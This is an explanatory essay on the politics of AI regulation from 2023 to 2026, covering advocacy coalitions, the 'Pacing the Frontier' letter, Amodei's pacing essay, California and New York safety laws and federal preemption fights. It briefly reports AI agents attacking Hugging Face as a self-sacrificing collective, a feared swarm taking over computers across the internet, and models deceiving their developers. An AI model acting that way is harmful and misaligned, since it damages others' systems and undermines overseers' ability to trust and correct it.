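Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI mostly work on laws that might pass soon. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. Encode later co-sponsored California's frontier safety bills, extending its work from present harms to future catastrophes. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and helped found Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican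 strategist who helped organise the Tea Party movement, runs the Alliance for Secure AI.

They argue for starting small much as Carpenter and Ezell do, saying that regulators should learn from lighter rules first. Incident reports and outside tests would also train people who could later staff a stricter agency, and would survive a change of government more easily than a ban would.

Campaigners for a ban reply that incidents are reported only after they happen. They also worry that legislators who pass a transparency rule will think they have dealt with the problem. That worry is reasonable, but a ban can prevent incidents only if Congress passes it.

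### Unions, parents and digital-rights groups

Unions have won some limits on AI without any licensing law. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days, and its new contract stopped studios from treating AI as a writer and required them to tell writers when material was machine-made. The Teamsters want states to require a human operator in heavy self-driving lorries. A pause on frontier training would help neither group much, since existing models can already draft a script. The data-centre moratorium could divide the unions, because construction workers build them.

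Child-safety groups have the most direct evidence of harm. Parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, wants to keep companion chatbots away from minors. Because this harm has already happened, a free-market thinker could accept a narrow rule on children's use of chatbots and still oppose every licence for frontier models. Some child-safety groups also bargain with AI companies. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their rival California ballot proposals on children and AI.

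Digital-rights groups trust the companies least. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Fight for the Future's director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Statement* (2026) that people couldn't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they called their technology dangerous. Greer wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm already done, prevent future harm, and avoid "undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players".

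This puts the group closer to Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz than to MIRI on open models. If an open-weight model could help someone build a biological weapon, the group would have to choose between its aims, because strict regulation would then mean forbidding the model's release.

### Populist conservatives

Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, presents AI as a project of unelected billionaires. His programme, *War Room*, has a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, who covers efforts to merge people with machines. Senator Hawley made a similar case at a conservative conference in September 2025, arguing that AI threatened working people and that the leaders of AI companies wanted to transcend human nature.

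Like Sanders, populists such as Bannon believe ordinary people will suffer the harms of AI while a few companies collect the profits. Their support makes AI regulation harder to dismiss as a left-wing cause. But Bannon is one of the American right's fiercest critics of China, so he would probably find it hard to support a joint pause that relied on Beijing's promises.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

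On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said society might need more time, but competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the means to slow all frontier development. They asked the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing it.

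*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number passed 1,200 the next day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that a copy of the first day's list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous.

Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of his team's work every month. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX's AI staff were conspicuously missing.

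He also quoted a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that the signatories included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The letter is good evidence of alarm among the people in charge of research, but it doesn't reliably show what most employees think, because many of those who didn't sign may have agreed with it or never seen it.

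Critics suspected regulatory capture. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, answered that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere (O'Callahan, 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*). He is probably right, but sincere supporters of a rule can still help others profit from it, as Yandle's Baptists helped the bootleggers. A better answer to the critics is that the signatories did not ask for a rule that would keep anyone out of the market.

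### Why many signatories do not want a pause now

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want to be able to slow down later, and they gave several reasons for waiting in the comments that akrolsmir copied.

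Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly. She also warned against arbitrary thresholds. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. Opponents of pauses make all of these arguments.

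Dean Ball, a signatory who now works at OpenAI, had made such arguments himself, attacking the White House's release delays for their cost to developers. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent.

The reasoning resembles the case for buying a fire extinguisher. Suppose inspectors need two years to learn how to check who is training which AI models. If governments wait until the danger is obvious to start preparing, they will have no reliable way to slow AI for those two years. Starting now would waste a fairly small amount of money if the danger never comes.

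But the power to inspect data centres could spread to other uses, as civil libertarians warn. The signatories left this problem and the choice of tools for later. That vagueness helped them agree, since other signatories wanted much more. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban.

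Soares thought the letter was far too mild. In a commentary that Mowshowitz reproduced, he compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was 2 per cent or 90 per cent. He wrote that the authorities would close it at once, and that nobody would accept a statement that the bridge "could help create dramatically better commutes". The comparison works if his range of expert opinion is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to develop like a normal technology, would not accept it.

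### Amodei's September essay

Pressure on the companies grew over the next six weeks. On 4 September, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly, the lead sponsors of three state safety laws urged them to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Two days later, the novelist Robin Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, then resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

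In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that two developments had persuaded him of the need for pacing. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

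Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap. Each company would give outside evaluators similar access to what its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

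He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought another year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose had made much the same argument against pausing in 2023, which suggests that supporters and opponents of a pause may disagree less about whether capable models are valuable for alignment research than about when models are capable enough.

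Other company leaders responded the same day. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Musk's reply did not commit SpaceX to anything, but Altman's promise was specific enough for outsiders to check, and OpenAI announced its first agreements with evaluators in November.

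Karpf doubted that evaluators inside a company could stay independent without the legal backing that bank examiners have. He noted that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator doing the same work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts.

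Amodei partly agrees, since he asked governments to make access compulsory for every frontier company. A law would solve the problem of authority but not the problem of pay. Banks also hire examiners away from the regulators that supervise them.

In November, Amodei set out principles for a federal law. He wanted mandatory testing, a limit on how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development, as well as risk assessments and embedded evaluators. In a passage Lifland quotes, he said the government should be able to block training and internal use as well as public releases. This goes further than Anthropic's June framework, which dealt mainly with releases.

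Supporters of a ban still thought it too weak. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Lifland supported compulsory testing and evaluators but thought officials would struggle to judge which models were too risky. He still prefers his group's cap on research computing power, which is easier to measure.

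### Should one company stop alone?

People who agree about the danger also disagree about what a careful company should do if its rivals keep going. In October the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he would rather such a company stay ahead for now, and argued against the view that it must stop immediately and raise the alarm whatever the others do (Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*). If a global pause proves impossible, he thinks a company with a six-month lead should use it for safety research just before reaching superintelligence, when it has the most capable models to study and to help with the work.

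In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had criticised a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving argued that a company could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed, risking only part of its lead. He also thought companies would find it hard to keep a promise to stop if others did, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

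Irving's version seems better if a short pause has a real chance of persuading others, because the company can reverse the pause. Alexander's version depends on the company recognising the last safe moment while under the greatest commercial pressure it has ever faced. His version also gives a company that wants to race a respectable reason to do so.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from a few donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risks.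 Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another large donor and co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

That institute's biggest gift came in 2021, when Ethereum's co-creator, Vitalik Buterin, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time. This was more than five times what Leading the Future had raised by the end of 2025. The institute has less political power than that comparison suggests, because a charity, unlike a super PAC, may not spend money on electing candidates.

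The main criticism concerns influence in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a programme that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows drew lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested in Anthropic in 2021, which added to the suspicion, though Moskovitz later moved his shares into a non-profit vehicle.

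The investments are a conflict of interest, and anyone who discounts Andreessen's views because of his portfolio should discount these donors' views too. But the grants do not all serve the same commercial interest. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020 to MIRI, which wants to stop OpenAI's work altogether. Yudkowsky was also warning about superintelligence long before Open Philanthropy existed.

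Other supporters have different sources of funding. Unions rely mainly on members' dues, and Bannon has his own audience. Money from donors linked to effective altruism therefore explains the size of the safety organisations better than it explains the breadth of the opposition to AI companies.

### The price of a federal law

If Congress offered supporters of regulation a federal safety law that overrode state ones, they would have to decide what to give up. Amodei was open to a limited compromise as early as June 2025, when he opposed a ten-year block on state AI laws in a New York Times essay but accepted that a federal transparency standard could supersede state rules.

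Some groups would lose much more than others in the exchange. If Congress overrode only state laws on frontier models, the sponsors of those laws would lose what they had passed, but rules on chatbots and hiring software would stay in force. If it overrode every state AI law, parents and unions would lose protections in return for a law about dangers that are not their main concern. Many of them opposed the 2025 proposal, as did Bannon. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might think even the broader exchange worthwhile if the federal law could stop a dangerous model.

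Nearly all supporters would lose more than they gained from a federal transparency rule that replaced state laws. California and New York already have transparency rules, and the largest companies do business in both states. Congress could also weaken the federal rule later, when states could no longer pass stronger ones. Supporters could ask for a federal minimum that let states go further, but trade associations would then lose the uniformity that makes a federal law attractive to them.

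## How has the opposition changed AI legislation since 2023?

Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have persuaded legislators, governors and a president to drop many clauses, though they have also lost some fights badly. Successive drafts of a bill show what changed, but they are poor evidence of why. A clause may disappear because a lobbyist complained, because the governor never liked it, or because it was badly written.

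### How licensing dropped out

Licensing lost support first. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their training plans and safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not require them to get approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, Altman, who had called for licensing in the Senate two years earlier, told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous".

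OpenAI's reversal fits the theory that companies defeated licensing, but there are other explanations. Academic critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued against licensing on its merits, and Congress passes few technology laws of any kind. Hawley and Blumenthal, among the industry's harshest critics in the Senate, also retreated from licensing to mandatory testing.

Events in 2026 suggest that officials' sense of danger mattered more than any of these. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes a sharp change in Washington after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. He reports that senior officials considered licensing frontier models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. The administration disliked regulation, but it revived the idea within weeks of seeing a model that alarmed it.

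### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

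The developer judged the risk and no official had to approve a release, so this was not a licence. The state attorney general could sue if the developer broke the rules and someone got hurt.

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes intense lobbying against California's AI safety bill, which would have set a national standard in practice because Congress had not passed one. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024). The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator did much of the public campaigning against it.

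- **Developers could go to prison if someone misused their model.** This was false. Early drafts made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so they risked prosecution only for deliberately lying to the state.
- **The bill would crush start-ups.** This was mostly false, since hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training a model. But early drafts did not make clear when a company that adapted someone else's model became responsible for it. Wiener fixed this by exempting companies that spent less than $10 million on the adaptation.
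- **The shutdown rule would end open-weight models.** This was a fair reading of the early drafts, which seemed to require developers to switch off copies they no longer controlled. Wiener limited the rule to models under the developer's control.

The biggest cuts to SB 1047 came in August 2024. Wiener replaced a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, with a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing department, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He also removed the perjury clause and most of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a letter the month before. Anthropic, which was willing to support an amended bill, therefore changed the text more than the companies that wanted to defeat it.

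Those companies still won when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, after the state Senate had passed it 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly by about three to one in August. The advocacy groups behind the bill, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that they would keep working on AI safety legislation.

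### Newsom's reasons, a year later

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main objections to the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, regardless of how people used it. Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

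Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, even though both of his objections to the vetoed bill also apply to it. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, reserves its strictest requirements for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and makes no distinction based on how customers use the model. His stated reasons therefore can't fully explain the veto. The main difference between the bills is that SB 53 requires much less of developers.

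Lobbying could explain Newsom's preference for a lighter law, but his own views and those of his allies might have led him to veto SB 1047 anyway. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month before the veto, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted. He was also proud that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged him to reject the bill.

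Newsom had also asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. The group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built SB 53 around these. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A summer draft also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

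The law's formal requirements are easy to meet. Bullock says Musk's company xAI complies with a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by wide margins in both houses. Its sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a Democrat who lost a race for Congress the following year. The bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

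New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Kathy Hochul used this power in December 2025 to replace most of the bill's text with language from SB 53. The sponsors kept a few stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
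|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

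Hochul's changes cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and removed the ban on dangerous releases, the only clause that could have kept a model off the market. Technology companies and investors had lobbied for changes like these. Hochul said that matching California would give developers one standard across the two leading technology states. That is a reasonable argument for shared definitions and forms, but a weaker one for dropping the ban, since a developer could have obeyed both laws by following the stricter one. About a week before Hochul signed the bill, Trump signed an order attacking state AI laws, which may have made a modest law look safer to defend.

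Legislators elsewhere have since revived one of the discarded ideas, independent audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois's frontier law, passed in 2026, requires them for large developers. Bullock expects the audits to be weak, because the companies will choose and pay the auditors and the law gives no agency clear power to set standards for them. In Virginia, early versions of a bill would have licensed auditors, but the version that became law only orders a study.

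### The Senate's 99–1 vote

After weakening these bills one at a time, opponents tried to stop state AI laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. It covered any state law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except general laws and those that helped AI spread. Supporters pointed to the more than 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures that year. The Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were lobbying for the moratorium.

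The budget bill appealed to the moratorium's supporters because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority. But Senate rules allow only provisions that affect spending or revenue in such a bill, so Senator Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. The moratorium was a major policy, but it took up only a short passage of an enormous bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said after voting for the bill that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would otherwise have voted no.

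An unusually wide alliance opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it, as did 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators. Child-safety groups, unions, musicians, AI safety organisations and Steve Bannon also fought it. Many opponents had no interest in frontier models. Governors wanted to keep their powers, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law that stops companies from copying their voices.

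Cruz negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to try to save the moratorium. They agreed to cut it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics objected that the condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it early on 1 July.

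The vote count overstates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz and other senators who had supported it voted to remove it once they had lost. The defeat is still strong evidence that money and political access were not enough to pass a measure that threatened so many people's existing laws. The measure's flaws also helped its opponents, since it blocked nearly all state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules.

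### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried again in autumn 2025 to block state AI laws. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language, and Trump demanded "one Federal Standard". The leaders hoped to attach the language to the annual defence bill but dropped it in December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called the proposal "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". The article also cited a Forbes estimate that the two sides were spending $150 million on the fight.

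Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, it told federal agencies to sue states, threaten their broadband grants and look for existing federal powers that might override their rules. Jung (2026) found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only the Justice Department had met its deadline by late June 2026. The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, which held up the Federal Communications Commission, and the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a policy statement.

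The Justice Department did help stop one law, Colorado's 2024 act to prevent AI from discriminating against people in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, a court blocked the act three days later, and legislators advanced a narrower replacement. The speed suggests that the state was already looking for a way out of the act. The governor had publicly expressed misgivings when he signed it, and legislators had postponed it in 2025, before any federal lawsuit.

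Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, concluded that lawsuits were too slow and uncertain to replace an act of Congress. The White House seems to have agreed, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a law overriding state rules that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update reported that the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would still let them protect children and consumers, fight fraud and decide where data centres could go. Those exceptions would protect several of the groups that had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium.

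### The order on frontier models

Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models about three hours before the White House ceremony was due to start on 21 May 2026. Some of the company executives he had invited were already flying to Washington.

Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks spoke to Trump in the day before he delayed his AI executive order, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) also credited Sacks and Zuckerberg with a key role. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had called without anyone else knowing and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could become licensing and help China. The industry was divided, since OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*,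 2026).

One of Axios's sources gave a different reason, saying that Trump "just hates regulation". The two explanations could both be true, because Trump would have needed little persuading if he already disliked the order. However, he had been ready to sign it until the calls came.

He signed a revised version on 2 June, and comparing it with the leaked May draft gives a rough idea of what the objections achieved. The draft already made the reviews voluntary and disclaimed any licensing scheme. The main known change was to the review period. The draft would have let companies give the government a model up to 90 days before release. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets them do so up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The shorter period reduces the commercial cost of delay that Dean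 Ball complained about.

The phone calls therefore delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review by up to two-thirds, but they did not stop the order. Trump's coalition was divided. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing.

The disclaimer establishes only that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, so it does not limit powers that officials get from other laws. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable model. Bullock calls this a licensing regime in practice. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that scrapping the voluntary scheme would leave the government to improvise under pressure. The scheme survived, but the government still improvised in June, before the scheme's details were due in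 August.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law, the Great American AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft offered each side something it had failed to get elsewhere.

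Opponents of state regulation would get a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, while supporters of regulation would get national versions of the California and New York rules and the audits that California had dropped. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and again every six months, and could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year.

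The draft would not let anyone veto a release, and Bullock pointed out that it does not clearly specify what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. He still judged it the best federal framework proposed so far, and thought the federal government could write and enforce detailed audit rules far better than Illinois could.

He nevertheless opposed the draft because of its block on state laws. Nobody knows exactly which laws it would cover, since no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". SB 53 and the RAISE Act would almost certainly be blocked. A child-safety law that made companies change how they train chatbots might be blocked too. Bullock thought most AI safety groups would support the bill or stay neutral if the block clearly covered only frontier safety laws, because the federal rules would then replace about as much as they removed.

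Other reactions to the draft were less favorable. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue", and Anthropic wanted courts to read its block on state laws narrowly.

The draft itself has gone no further, but on 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It keeps the transparency reports, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors say it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national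 rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is stricter than the June draft on one point, because it restores the state laws' duty to report a model that deceives its developer.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

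Congress has not imposed the federal audits or licences that opponents object to, but it has also left in force SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which supporters want to keep.

### What Trump said from September to November

Trump could revive or kill any of these bills, and his statements in the autumn of 2026 seemed mixed. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. He added that the country could put up guardrails but that "whoever wins with AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Sacks defended light regulation the same weekend. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Sacks and others claimed that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, had coordinated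 with non-profits that favour government controls. Coxon said he had acted alone.

On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" at his summit with Xi Jinping and did not expect the meeting to produce any guardrails (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In early November he sounded more open to them, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). At the same gathering Xi called for countries to cooperate on safety (Euronews,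 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

Trump's tone changed more than his position. In both September and November, he accepted guardrails in principle without saying which ones, and gave competition with China as his reason for caution. A bill's sponsors could therefore hope to win his signature by calling their audits guardrails, but could not count on it. The events of May also suggest that his answer may depend on who speaks to him last.

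### The campaign for delay in Europe

Opponents achieved a clearer delay in the European Union, where the AI Act had been law since August 2024. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Lobbying probably helped, as did American pressure and the Commission's own worries about European competitiveness. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also badly late, so some delay would have been hard to avoid. The companies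 had also wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, but those took effect on time in August 2025, so the campaign did little to loosen the rules on frontier models.

### Do demands for a pause backfire?

Leicht and Bostrom both warn that campaigning for a pause could strengthen its opponents. Leicht argues that moderate politicians who want to look balanced need something extreme to reject, and that they lose nothing by condemning a pause. He notes that moderate Democrats, including Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the data-centre moratorium within hours of its introduction, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First".

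Campaigners often reply that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates want a milder version of the same thing, and that no moderate in Congress was proposing a gentler pause. Research on other movements partly supports him. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical faction could increase support for a moderate one in the same movement. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as damaging property, rather than more extreme demands, and most campaigners for an AI pause combine extreme demands with peaceful tactics.

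Showing that demands for a pause caused a backlash would require evidence that they led to organised opposition and that this opposition weakened laws. There is some evidence for the first link. Thierer's complaint about a "technopanic" and Andreessen's essay both appeared within months of the 2023 pause letter. But the larger campaigns were mostly about other issues. Opponents of SB 1047 objected to audits and liability, and supporters of the 2025 moratorium complained mainly about the number and variety of state laws, most of which had nothing to do with a pause.

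The best evidence for the second link comes from May 2026, when one of Axios's sources dismissed the order on frontier models as "just something doomers wanted". The order was voluntary and mostly about the government's own cybersecurity, so people who called it that may have objected more to its supporters than to its contents. Even so, Trump signed a slightly weaker version less than two weeks later.

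Leicht's prediction for Congress has not held up well so far. In the months after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their moratorium, a Republican and a Democrat proposed compulsory audits, and Warner himself wanted to give the National Security Agency mandatory access to frontier models. This doesn't prove that the moratorium helped, since Mythos appeared two weeks after it and Trahan cited the model's abilities as her reason for backing a federal law. But any backlash against the demand for a pause was too weak to stop mainstream proposals from getting stricter.

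There is better evidence that attempts to block state laws strengthened the case for regulation. The terms of each proposal show that its sponsors felt they had to offer more than before.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What supporters of regulation would get or keep |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | General laws only |
| Cruz-Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for five years | Some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses |
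| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others with "undue burdens" | State powers over child safety, fraud and zoning |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of models, for three years | Federal transparency rules, incident reports and audits |

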